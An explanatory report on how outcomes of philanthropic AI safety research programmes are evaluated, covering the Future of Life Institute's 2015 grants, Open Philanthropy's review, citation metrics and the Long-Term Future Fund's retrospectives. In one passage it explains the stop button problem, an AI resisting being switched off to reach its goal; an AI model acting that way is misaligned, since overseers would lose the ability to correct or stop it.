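# Evaluating the outcomes of philanthropic AI safety research programmes

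## How AI safety research programmes are funded and what counts as success

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways their makers did not intend. AI companies do some of this research, as do universities, nonprofits and small independent teams. Private donors fund a large share of the work outside companies, often through programmes in which a funder's staff choose a theme, invite proposals and pick the projects. It is hard to establish whether such a programme succeeded, because the donors ultimately want to lower the chance of disaster, and nobody can measure that chance.

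Five funders come up repeatedly in the published attempts to find out:

- Coefficient Giving, which used the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest, and works mainly with the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz through their foundation, Good Ventures.
- The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 mostly small, early-stage grants between 2017 and 2026, when its managers closed it and EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* took its place.
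- Manifund practises regranting: it gives chosen experts, in Manifund's own description, "an independent budget" from which they recommend grants on their own judgement.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises rounds in which invited evaluators recommend grants, chiefly to the investor Jaan Tallinn.
- Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, funds mostly academic research.

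### What a managed programme is

A managed programme is a set of grants on a chosen theme that a funder's own staff plan, select and monitor. It differs from regranting, where outside experts choose the grants, and from a donation to an organisation's general budget.

Funders first choose a theme. Schmidt Sciences built its 2026 Science of Trustworthy AI programme on a research agenda with three aims: to explain and forecast why trained models end up with goals that fail under new conditions, to develop measurements and interventions that hold up outside the test they came from, and to oversee systems whose work people can no longer check directly. Staff then turn the theme into a request for proposals (RFP), a public call for projects. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a fellowship listing from the research training programme MATS, says that a single section of an RFP usually needs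 a slow literature review and the opinions of many outsiders. The 2025 call announced in *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* covered 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million in five months and asked applicants to begin with a 300-word expression of interest.

At Schmidt Sciences, staff and external reviewers judge proposals on fit with the agenda, rigour, potential impact, feasibility, the team and the cost. One common reason it gives for rejecting applicants is that they do not state what would happen if the project succeeded and what anyone would learn if it failed. A reviewer who returns three years later needs that statement, because without it almost any result can pass for the intended one. Open Philanthropy has asked its programme officers similar questions about how a grant could end up having no impact and how the organisation will evaluate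 it.

Funders differ in what they do after making an award. Schmidt Sciences offers computing power, credits for commercial models, help from software engineers, and workshops. At Open Philanthropy, the staff member who investigated a grant contacted the grantee about every six months, by phone or with a form, and investigated again if the grant came up for renewal. Coefficient Giving asks for no formal written reports by default. Where the law requires them, it keeps them short and does not use them to evaluate the grant or decide on renewal. Much of what the funder learns about results is therefore probably in staff members' notes and memories. In *Closing the LTFF* (2026), the outgoing head of the Long-Term Future Fund made a related point, arguing that the name should not pass to a new team because the fund's record mostly reflects particular people's judgement.

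Some projects start with the funder rather than with a call for proposals. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post by a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, describes a shift towards creating grantees, in which staff identify a gap, recruit a founder to fill it and help the new organisation start. This takes far more staff time per dollar, and the team closed an RFP to free up time for it. When the funder's staff thought of the project and found the founder, it is more plausible that the project would not otherwise exist, but an evaluator also has to count the loss of the work the founder gave up to run it.

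### The chain from money to lower risk

The case for any such programme depends on a series of steps. Funders pay for projects, which produce outputs such as papers, datasets, tools or trained researchers. Outputs may lead to outcomes, which are the changes they cause, such as a company testing its models differently before release. Funders hope that these outcomes lower the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI, which is the final aim.

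The first links are easy to observe, since anyone can count papers and check that a dataset exists. Outcomes are harder to observe. A company may use a tool without telling anyone, and even when the use is public, outsiders rarely learn whether it changed a decision. The effect on the final aim can't be observed at all. If twenty years pass without a catastrophe, the research may have worked or the danger may have been smaller than people feared, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the grants.

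In some causes, funders can measure the final aim directly. In announcing its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) cited the case of lead poisoning in Bangladesh, where a study found high levels of lead in turmeric, the food safety authority acted, and a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%. Where the aim is a lower probability of catastrophe (its example is bioterrorism, but the difficulty is the same for AI), Coefficient Giving finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less informative and relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking. An intermediate goal is an outcome that the funder believes leads to the final aim, so a programme can meet all its intermediate goals and still make no progress towards the final aim if that belief is wrong.

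Projects can also fail at a much earlier stage. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* acknowledges that many of the scientific projects the organisation funds complete their research without materially advancing the field. A business with such results would eventually run out of money, but a grant programme doesn't face that pressure, so its funder has to look for evidence of failure.

Evaluators have mostly looked at several outcomes, including papers, citations and the use of funded tools by AI companies. Papers and citations are the most direct results of funding. They are easy to count, and a citation at least suggests that another researcher noticed the work, but neither shows whether an AI system became safer. Use of funded tools is a step closer to that goal, because a company that adopts a tool has changed its practices. In *Regranting in 2026*, for example, Manifund cites its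 early funding of software that Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use to study the inner workings of models.

People entering the field are awkward to place. A trained researcher is an output and the job that researcher takes two years later is an outcome, while the bearing on risk depends on what the person then works on. (Hence the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY, which weights a year of research labour by who does it, how able they are, how relevant the topic is and when it is done.)

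Counterfactual impact, the last of the four, is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant or programme. Evaluators can ask about it at every link in the chain, such as how many of the papers would have appeared anyway, or how many of the people would have entered the field on their own.

### What would have happened anyway

A hypothetical programme funds ten equally good projects at $100,000 each. Another donor would have paid for six of them. The programme funded ten projects for $1 million, but only four exist because of it, so by that count each additional project cost $250,000.

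This count is incomplete, though, because the other donor still has $600,000. If the donor spends it on six different projects that are just as good and that nobody else would have funded, the field gains ten projects in total. The programme has then had its full effect, even though the other donor funded six of the ten. If the donor can find only projects half as good, the programme's impact is worth 4 + (6 × 0.5) = 7 projects. If the donor spends the money on something unrelated to AI safety, the impact is worth 4 projects.

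In general, for projects of equal size and value,

counterfactual impact = *a* + *r* × *d*

where *a* is the number of projects that no one else would have funded, *d* is the number that someone else would have funded, and *r* is the value of what the displaced money does instead, relative to the projects it would have gone to. An evaluator can get at *a* and *d*, roughly, by asking grantees whether they had other offers. Grantees usually cannot know *r*. It depends on the other donor's next choice, and it could even exceed 1 if that donor had been about to make a mistake.

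Without a given grantmaker, a project may still get the same grant later. According to the Coefficient Giving recruitment post, when the team hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have granted usually sit in an account for another year. In that case, the extra grantmaker gets the projects funded a year earlier, which may be worth a lot if AI is advancing quickly but is less than the full value of the projects.

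The value of the displaced donor's next choice depends on the marginal grant, the last one a funder can afford, which shows what extra money buys. Most funders never publish their marginal grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund comes close because of how it makes decisions. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that each evaluator draws up a marginal utility function for every applicant, a schedule of how much good each further dollar would do as the applicant's total rises. The funder draws up similar schedules for how far to defer to each evaluator. With these schedules in a computer, it is easy to estimate what a bigger budget would have bought.

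Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives the answers for an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had the largest published recommendation of the round, at about $2 million, yet it would have received only $20,000 of the next $5 million. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, had a recommendation of $548,000 and would have received another $220,000, rising to $1.21 million if the budget had grown by $15 million. So the evaluators could think very highly of an organisation and still see little use in giving it more just then. (These are judgements made in advance; nobody has measured what the dollars would have done.)

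The same distinction came up in the comments on the recruitment post. One commenter said that five organisations, including METR, could each use another $10 million well, and asked how money could be going unspent for lack of staff. The grantmaker answered that a good organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may be seeking other donors to avoid depending on one, it may be waiting to be investigated, or it may have uses for more money that do some good but fall below the return Coefficient Giving requires at the margin. Only the last reason suggests that the extra money would do more good elsewhere. An organisation waiting to be investigated is held up by the funder, which suggests that good grants are going unmade.

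### Rare successes and possible harm

Many of these funders expect most of their grants to achieve little. Open Philanthropy explained the reasoning in 2016 under the name "hits-based giving", which means funding many risky projects in the expectation that a few large successes will justify the rest. It compared two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both would prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so a funder who cares only about expected value should be indifferent between them. Open Philanthropy was open to work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the potential benefit was large enough. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund takes the same view of small early grants.

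Results are hard to judge when a programme relies on a few large successes. If each grant independently has a 10% chance of a large success, a programme of ten grants has about a 35% chance of producing none (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). With twenty grants, the chance is still about 12%. A funder can therefore choose grants well and have no large successes, so a high failure rate is weak evidence against a programme. But a funder whose grants are bad can use the same reasoning, claiming that a large success may still come. Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the value of its whole regranting programme. They can if someone can estimate their value and show that the grants made the difference, and if no other grant in the portfolio did serious damage.

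Risky philanthropy differs from risky investment because it can do more damage than losing the money put in, which is the most that shareholders in a failed company can lose. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* includes an objection to the popular image of donors as gold prospectors: a prospector cannot find a negative amount of gold, but a funded project can publish dangerous information, intensify competition between AI companies or bring powerful AI closer. Safety research can also do harm, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it a better product and so speed up the development that the funder wanted more time to prepare for.

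Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* shows how the possibility of harm lowers a grant's expected value. If $1 million buys a 40% chance of 100 units of social benefit and a 60% chance of nothing, the expected value is 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If it instead buys a 40% chance of gaining 100 units, a 20% chance of losing 100 units and a 40% chance of nothing, the expected value falls to 20 units, or one for every $50,000. An evaluator whose scoring scale starts at zero would record a 40% success rate in both cases and miss the difference.

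Funders often don't know whether reaching an intermediate goal would be good or bad in the long run, a problem Open Philanthropy calls "sign uncertainty". For example, tighter regulation of AI in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might favor development in countries with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy reported meeting this problem in both technical research and AI policy work, but more often in policy.

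One of the grants on its list went to OpenAI in 2017, five years before the company released ChatGPT. A commenter under the recruitment post called that grant "fairly terrible" in hindsight. The commenter may be right, but showing this would require knowing what the money changed at OpenAI, and whether the company would have found the same sum elsewhere and used it in much the same way.

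## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants: papers, citations and a funder's own review

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Elon Musk soon gave the institute $10 million for research, and it issued what Open Philanthropy regarded as the first formal request for proposals in AI safety. According to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, nearly 300 applicants competed and 37 projects received about $7 million in total. Some of the funded researchers wanted to build systems that learn people's preferences by watching them, while others studied legal liability or the control of autonomous weapons.

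Open Philanthropy supplied $1,186,000 of the money and published a review of the results in April 2017, a year and a half into the projects. The review is short and heavily hedged, but it is more useful than a list of papers because Open Philanthropy asked which projects would not have existed without its money.

### The reasons for the extra money

Musk's contribution to the RFP could not exceed $6 million, and the institute had to spend it at $2 million a year for three years, so any shorter project left money unused in the later years. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes how Howie Lempel, a staff member, and Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who is now chief executive of Anthropic, read the first-round applications and concluded that good proposals would go unfunded. Open Philanthropy sent representatives to the selection panel's meeting in late June and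 settled on a sum that would pay for every proposal in the panel's strongest group.

At the outset, Open Philanthropy also thought it very unlikely that the extra proposals would otherwise have been funded through this RFP, but fairly likely that some of the projects would have found another donor. It thought the biggest risk was that the research would contribute nothing useful to the field. It planned to track papers and conference presentations, but did not expect to be able to say with confidence how successful the projects were.

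### What Open Philanthropy concluded in 2017

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) begins with Lempel's view that the prospect of a grant had given the funder a useful role in selecting proposals. Amodei joined the review panel and argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy believed, but was not certain, that the ten would have been rejected in the first round without Amodei. Lempel reworked the budgets of about ten projects to fit the three-year rule. Looking back, Lempel thought the benefits of taking part were worth the money but was less sure that they were worth the time.

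The four grants are weaker evidence than they look, because winning a grant shows that a panel liked the proposal, not that the research that followed was good. The budget was also limited, so a proposal funded because of Amodei's advocacy may have displaced another near the cutoff. In that case, the gain is the difference in value between the two, which nobody has estimated.

Next comes the question of whether the RFP had the good effects that Open Philanthropy had hoped for. Daniel Dewey, who had helped the institute run the competition and had since become Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, sorted most of the projects into groups:

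| Projects | Open Philanthropy's view in April 2017 |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 | Promising enough that it might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the RFP |
| 6 | Policy and strategy work; at least some of it would probably have happened anyway |
| 8 | Run by people in the effective altruism movement, who would have been somewhat likely to do similar work anyway |
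| 2 | Training in reasoning skills by the Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme; probably valuable |

These groups add up to 29 projects, so at least eight of the 37 get no verdict here. Open Philanthropy doubted the counterfactual impact of up to 14 projects and thought only nine were both promising and dependent on the RFP. Dewey had low confidence in many of these judgements because he had not studied the projects in depth.

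Open Philanthropy also looked for effects on the wider field. The grants supported a workshop at a large machine learning conference in 2016, which seemed to have gone well. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) had put similar language into one of its own calls for proposals after contacting Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and grantee. But the NSF official contacted him partly because of an open letter from the institute, and Open Philanthropy could not say whether the RFP had played any part. It suspected a link to a new explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, but had no specific evidence for one.

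### From 43 papers to about nine

Open Philanthropy then tried to work out which projects it was responsible for. About eight of the 37 fell below the funding line when it decided to contribute. Based on their first-year reports, six of the eight appeared to have gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

Those eight projects change how much credit Open Philanthropy can take. The institute reported that the whole programme had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. If Open Philanthropy claims a share of the papers in proportion to the projects its money added, it gets

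43 × 8/37 ≈ 9 papers.

This rough illustration assumes that every project produced the same number of papers, that all eight projects would have gone unfunded, and that nobody would have written the papers otherwise.

The projects didn't produce equal numbers of papers. The figure of 43 comes from the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017), which lists the publications and names the grant recipient for nearly every one. Only 18 recipients appear on the list, and three of them account for 14 papers. Based on this list, Open Philanthropy could be credited with anywhere from no papers to 26, depending on which eight projects were the marginal ones.

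Open Philanthropy had doubts about the second assumption too. It had come to think that some of the eight might have won grants anyway, with the panel cutting other budgets to make room. If two of the eight would have gone ahead and half of the remaining papers would have appeared regardless, nine papers shrink to three or four. (Adding the four projects that Amodei championed pushes the figure the other way, to about 14 if they don't overlap with the eight, before any deduction for the proposals they displaced.)

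The tally of six good projects and two weaker ones is also hard to use. Open Philanthropy gave no matching tally for the other 29 projects, so a funder setting its next budget can't tell whether the marginal grants did worse than the rest. Nobody involved was a neutral judge either, though that doesn't make the verdicts wrong. The evidence came from the grantees' own reports, Dewey had helped to run the competition, Lempel had taken part in the work that Lempel was judging, and the institute's staff read the review before it came out.

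Outsiders cannot check the verdicts either, because Open Philanthropy mostly avoided naming projects. It wanted to give rough impressions of the programme without unfairly damaging anyone's reputation. That is a fair reason when the impressions come from a quick look, but it means readers cannot match the two disappointing projects to any papers they produced.

### Research under a new label

The experience left Open Philanthropy more worried about proposals that are about AI safety in name only, where researchers describe their project in the funder's terms and then carry on with work they would have done anyway. Counting papers is a poor way to detect this and may even encourage it, since a laboratory that continues an established line of work can publish quickly, while one that takes up an unfamiliar problem may publish nothing for a year.

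Judging roughly by the dates in the institute's list, some of the 43 papers would probably have existed without the programme. Most of the projects were due to start by September 2015. The list includes five papers from the main programme of AAAI, a large AI conference, in early 2016, and another that appeared online in October 2015. Researchers submit conference papers months ahead, so much of this work was probably under way before the grants began. The researchers may already have been working on the right problems, and the grants may have paid for their next papers.

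The relevance of a paper's subject to safety is harder to judge. The institute wrote a sentence or two about each paper on its list to explain why it mattered. The connection is obvious for a paper on making AI systems indifferent to being interrupted, but less so for papers on estimating how many solutions a logical problem has. The institute presented those papers as a step towards more reliable reasoning under uncertainty. The project's proposal included mathematical guarantees of this sort, so the papers may be what the grant was for, but they could also be earlier work relabelled as safety research.

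The small size of the grants may have made relabelling more likely, because it is much easier to fund a little more of a laboratory's existing work than to turn the laboratory towards a new problem with so little money. Many of the projects ran for three years on an average of around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost. Open Philanthropy was surprised by this in 2017, but its 2015 account partly explains why the grants were so small. The institute had advised finalists that they stood a better chance if they asked for less than $100,000.

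A newer technique could help a reviewer sort such papers in a funder's list. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by their titles and abstracts. One model picked out possible safety papers, erring on the side of including too many, and another graded whether safety was a side note, one of two equal goals, or the main goal of each. The first model selected 3,172 papers, and the second kept 2,182 of them.

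The grades are far from certain. When a model from a different family regraded a sample of safety and ethics papers, the two models agreed 85% of the time, but because most papers pass, much of that agreement could be chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46. A human check of 34 disagreements supported the original model's grade in 29. The abstract is also exactly where a researcher would put the new label, so finding relabelled work requires reading the papers and comparing them with what the same people were publishing before the grant.

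### The projects after 2017

The April 2017 review covers only about half of the three-year projects' duration. The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) lists 33 papers and 118 conferences and workshops. Adding the 33 papers to the earlier 43 would count some work twice, because at least three titles appear in both years' lists, one of them first as a workshop paper and then as a journal article. The second list also includes a magazine article, a paper still under review and another still in preparation.

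Kumar (2018), in *December, 2017 Newsletter*, called the first round "successful" and announced a second while some of the original projects still had most of a year to run. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) records that 181 teams applied to the new round and asked for $47 million, and that the institute could award $2 million. It is unclear how many of those teams would have been interested without the first round.

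The Future of Life Institute's web page for the programme, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, now lists it as completed. The page puts the total at $6.5 million, whereas the 2016 report put it at $7.1 million. It describes projects in the future tense of their original proposals, so a reader who wants to know what became of a particular project has to trace its researchers and papers individually.

The competition's largest effect may have been on Amodei's engagement with AI safety, which no list of papers could include. Open Philanthropy mentioned, with little confidence, that taking part might have increased it. Amodei went on to co-found Anthropic, one of the companies now building the most powerful AI systems. Nobody can establish whether the competition contributed to that, but if it did, even slightly, the consequences, good or bad, could easily outweigh those of the 43 papers.

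### What a count of papers includes

The institute described its 43 papers as published and peer-reviewed. Its own list has 42 entries, and seven of them name no journal, conference or workshop. These seven include a technical report, a working paper and several preprints, which are papers that authors post online before or instead of formal review. A strict evaluator would exclude all seven, including the working paper, which sets out one of the results the institute valued most. That result is logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved, and the institute thought it could transform several fields.

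It is also difficult to attribute a paper to a single grant. AI Impacts, a small project that studies the future of AI, had two funders in 2015. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reports $8,700 from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to last until September and $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute for the following year. Both funders could report a study begun under the first grant and finished under the second. Musk and Open Philanthropy could also claim it, since the second grant came from a pool of their money. Each claim would be true, but adding them together would count one study several times.

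Studies of the whole field often leave out preprints. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 conference papers on AI safety and AI ethics. It excluded preprints because nobody has reviewed them, many later appear at conferences and would be counted twice, and there is no practical way to find them all. Those are good reasons in a study of co-authorship, but a funder that excludes preprints can miss a lot of relevant work. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva identified, only 28 dealt with controlling untrustworthy AI systems, deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Much of the work on those subjects comes out as preprints, company reports and blog posts, so a count of conference papers could make a programme devoted to them look unproductive.

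Databases have gaps too. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 study, drew mainly on OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work, but added lists from the OpenAI and Anthropic websites because OpenAlex can be sparse on those companies' publications.

The definition of safety matters as much as the choice of database. In the first step of that study's classification, a paper needed only one word in its title or abstract from a list that included "testing", "evaluation" and "risk". Silva used a much narrower definition and put work on the robustness of ordinary machine learning systems in a separate class. By Silva's definition, some papers on the institute's 2016 list would probably not count as AI safety.

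AI tools add a new source of error. One reader complained about the entry on their own work in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a yearly survey of research groups and their recent work. Three outputs in the entry had titles that matched no real paper or post, and a critique it cited seemed not to exist. The reader blamed a language model. An evaluator who uses such a tool to compile a funder's results therefore needs to open every item before counting it. AI also reduces the work of writing a paper, so ten papers from a grant made today may represent less research than ten from 2016.

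### Citations and their corrections

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) ranks papers by citation count, but treats citations as a "weak proxy" for quality and impact. The study began with 576 papers that cited at least one of four starting works on value alignment, the problem of giving AI systems suitable values. It had to discard papers that used the term only in passing.

Raw counts also favour old papers and busy fields. The usual correction is to divide a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field, year and type:

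normalised score = *c* / *e*

where *c* is the number of citations the paper has received and *e* is that average. A score of 1 is average and a score of 2 means twice as many citations as usual. For a programme with *n* papers, the evaluator takes the mean of the scores:

programme score = (*c*₁/*e*₁ + *c*₂/*e*₂ + … + *c*ₙ/*e*ₙ) / *n*

Suppose a programme produced three papers. The oldest has 60 citations where the average is 30, so it scores 2. The others have 10 and 8 citations against averages of 20 and 16, so they score 0.5 each. The programme's score is the mean of the three, (2 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 1, which matches the average. A funder that cares mainly about rare successes would still want to see the three scores separately.

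The result depends heavily on what counts as the field. If the average machine learning paper of that year has 120 citations and the average AI ethics paper has 15, the paper with 60 citations scores 0.5 against machine learning and 4 against AI ethics. AI safety has no settled boundary, so an evaluator can often defend either choice.

Citation scores are unreliable for very new papers. One of the best-known papers on the institute's list, on how a machine can work out a person's goals by cooperating with them, appeared at a conference in December 2016, four months before Open Philanthropy published its review. Papers that new have very few citations on average. If the average is half a citation, a paper with one citation scores 2 and a paper with none scores 0, and that difference may depend on what one colleague happened to read.

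Waiting for citations to accumulate introduces a different distortion, because the field has grown so much. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, found that safety publications had been increasing since 2016. Silva counted 34 safety papers at the ten conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. If each paper cited ten earlier safety papers, that would make 340 citations in 2020 and 12,820 in 2025, so an old paper could collect many more without becoming more useful.

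Comparing a paper's citations with those of other AI papers from the same year corrects for the general rise in AI citations after 2015, which *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) documents. It doesn't correct for the faster growth of safety research, which rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers in Silva's data. A safety paper from 2016 therefore gains on its contemporaries simply because its subject became popular. An evaluator could instead compare it only with other safety papers from 2016, but that would remove the effect of the field's growth, which Open Philanthropy hoped the grants would bring about.

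AI-written papers could also raise normalised scores. If a field has 100 papers averaging 10 citations each, a paper with 20 citations scores 2. Adding 100 machine-written papers that nobody cites lowers the average to 5, so the same paper scores 4. If the new papers cite old work, the old papers' raw citation counts rise too.

Even a fair citation score would not show whether a finding is correct. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot check of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication or an outside audit of its central claim. Ten papers are too few to describe a field, and a larger study is in progress. But a funder can, with little effort, check whether anyone outside the original team has repeated the result of each important paper in its own portfolio.

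## The Long-Term Future Fund: grading grants two years later

Counting papers makes some sense for grants to university laboratories, whose job is to publish. The Long-Term Future Fund mostly supported individuals and new projects, and many grantees never planned to write a paper. They made videos, ran workshops or took time off to retrain. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), the researcher Nuño Sempere tried to judge such projects by whether each grant had done as well as expected.

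In December 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund described its aim as improving the long-term course of civilisation through grants that address catastrophic risks, especially from advanced AI and pandemics. The grants in its first two rounds had gone mostly to established organisations, with little explanation. A new team, which included Oliver Habryka, then began to fund more speculative projects and publish longer explanations of its choices. Sempere reviewed that team's rounds of November 2018 and April 2019.

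The April round was by far the larger. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) puts it at $875,150 for 21 grantees. An unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived after the first call for applications, so the managers reopened applications for two weeks. Most of the money that Sempere followed up therefore came from a single round in which the managers had far more to spend than they had planned.

### The five grades

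Sempere searched briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (the last two are discussion sites that many grantees use), and contacted a few people directly. By then the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. The projects were too different to compare on one scale, so Sempere asked whether each had achieved the purpose stated in the fund's published reasons for the grant, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed.

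Sempere left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. The other 23 received these grades:

| Grade | Dollars | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | $178,500 (22%) | 6 (26%) |
| As successful as expected | $147,250 (18%) | 5 (22%) |
| Not as successful as hoped for | $80,000 (10%) | 3 (13%) |
| Not successful | $110,000 (13%) | 3 (13%) |
| Very little information | $287,900 (36%) | 6 (26%) |
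| All graded grants | $803,650 | 23 |

Sempere published the reasoning for only two of these grades. One was for a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, which Sempere graded "more successful than expected". Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at 7 cents a view, assuming one such grant a year. Miles also had income from supporters and probably from advertising, so the fund could not take credit for every view, but Sempere thought that even 30 cents a view would be cheap.

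The other grant was $50,000 to Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Sempere found the grant hard to assess without knowing Russian and relied on the organiser's account. According to the organiser, the grant kept the centre running until 2020, after which the centre supported itself and moved online, with 8 to 12 events a week. Sempere graded the grant "as successful as expected".

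Neither grade depends on whether anyone's work on catastrophic risk changed. Sempere acknowledged this for Miles, writing that the value of the videos probably depends on whether they produce researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which is hard to measure. The figures also include grants outside AI safety research, such as the Moscow grant.

### What the missing information could change

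Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations, which is 48%. If all six grants with very little information had also succeeded, the figure would be 74%:

lowest success rate = (6 + 5) / 23 ≈ 48%

highest success rate = (6 + 5 + 6) / 23 ≈ 74%

Measured in dollars, the range is wider, from about 41% to 76%, because the six unknown grants averaged about $48,000, compared with about $30,000 for the rest. Including the five excluded grants, which could also have succeeded or failed, widens the range to 39–79% by number of grants and 33–81% by dollars.

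Sempere wrote of a "30 to 40% success rate", which is lower than the table supports. The figures fall in that range only if the five excluded grants count towards the total but not as successes. The quoted rate also doesn't show how little anyone knew about a third of the money.

After following up some of the grants, Sempere found that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Sempere had at first been inclined to count the unknown grants as failures. A missing YouTube channel is good evidence that a video project failed, but an online search might find nothing about someone who retrained and took a job, or who advised other researchers in private.

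Suppose that half of 100 grants succeed, and that a quick search finds nothing on 30% of the successes and 50% of the failures. The evaluator then has no information on 40 grants, 15 successes and 25 failures. Finding nothing about a grant lowers the chance that it succeeded from 50% to about 38%, but an evaluator who marks all 40 as failures will be wrong about 15 of them.

### Why the individual grades stayed private

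Sempere wrote a longer version assessing each grant and shared it with some of the fund's managers, a few of whom found it at least somewhat useful. Sempere decided not to publish it because many grantees would find a public grade unwelcome or stressful, and a researcher who had taken a risky bet and produced nothing might be treated worse because of the grade. The grades were also speculative, and a wrong one could harm a grantee much more than a correct one would help readers.

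Open Philanthropy had similar reasons for leaving out project names in its 2017 review of the Future of Life Institute's grants. The concern is stronger here, since judging a grant to one person is hard to separate from judging that person. But the secrecy makes the 48% figure hard to use. As one commenter pointed out, readers can't see what Sempere counted as a failure. They also have no comparable figure for another funder.

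Some of the patterns Sempere reported may still be useful. Grantees with experience in the work they proposed seemed to do significantly better, and grants for conferences and workshops generally succeeded. Researchers with a well-defined plan also did better, but Sempere warned that this could be hindsight, since a plan that failed may look vaguer afterwards. Someone who had read the private version found few surprises and thought regular readers of the two forums could have guessed most of the results. Either the community already had a good sense of who was doing well, or the grades partly measured reputation.

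### A video game that never appeared

The debate over the fund's results became more heated in 2024, when a critic reviewed its grants and singled out one from July 2022. The fund had given $100,000 to a small company, Lone Pine Games, to develop and market a video game about the stop button problem. The problem is that an AI system pursuing a goal may resist being switched off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. Almost two years later, the critic could find no trace of the game outside the fund's records. The company's only release was a city-building game from 2020, which it had since abandoned.

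The critic argued that even a decent game would have added little, because Miles had explained the same problem in videos in 2017. The money could instead have saved the lives of 20 to 30 children, or paid for cataract surgery for around 4,000 people. The critic also mentioned many other disappointing grants, including some to independent researchers who had published no papers, and called for a thorough evaluation of the fund's record.

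The fund manager who had evaluated the grant conceded that it looked bad in retrospect and that they probably wouldn't make it again. They defended it on the grounds that most early-stage projects of this kind come to nothing, and that $100,000 buys only two to five months of a good software engineer's time at market rates. Good projects were also much harder to find than money when the fund made the grant. Money was unusually plentiful, partly because of donations linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed later that year.

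The comparison with cataract surgery is a complaint about the fund's purpose, since donors gave the money to reduce long-term risks and the fund could not have spent it on eye operations. A commenter made a better objection, which was that nobody can predict whether a game will catch on, but there should be much less risk that it never gets made. Hits-based giving can justify paying for a game that may find no players, but it doesn't explain why the developer should receive the whole sum before showing any work.

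The fund had not staged the payments. A manager said staging might have been a good idea in this case, and that the fund had used it before, but that agreeing on criteria could easily double the time needed to evaluate an application. Grantees had to send progress reports every six months. The fund could also reclaim money, though the manager was reluctant to do so for poor progress unless both sides had agreed beforehand on what counted as good progress. The manager believed the developer had put in the promised hours.

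Even a finished game might not have settled the argument. Another of the fund's managers brought up a game about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, which drew more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. This manager knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of it and estimated its traceable long-term impact at about zero. Someone else in the discussion, also without survey data, knew several people who had discovered safety ideas through the game and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000.

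The managers agreed that the fund should publish more about how its grants had turned out. One said that the fund had commissioned some retrospective work and was unhappy with the results, but didn't explain why. This manager hoped to make a better attempt a priority in the following six months, and asked to see the critic's other examples to compare them with the grantees' progress reports. We can't learn much about several hundred grants from one bad one that was chosen because it looked bad, but the critic didn't have the fund's reports on the others.

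### What a success rate shows when a few grants matter most

The evaluator's defence assumes that successes elsewhere made up for failures like this one. Readers of the 2021 review had already argued about whether they could judge this from its success rate. Sempere found the rate disappointing at first, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One commenter's first reaction was the opposite, that the fund probably wasn't taking enough risk, since so many grants had gone well.

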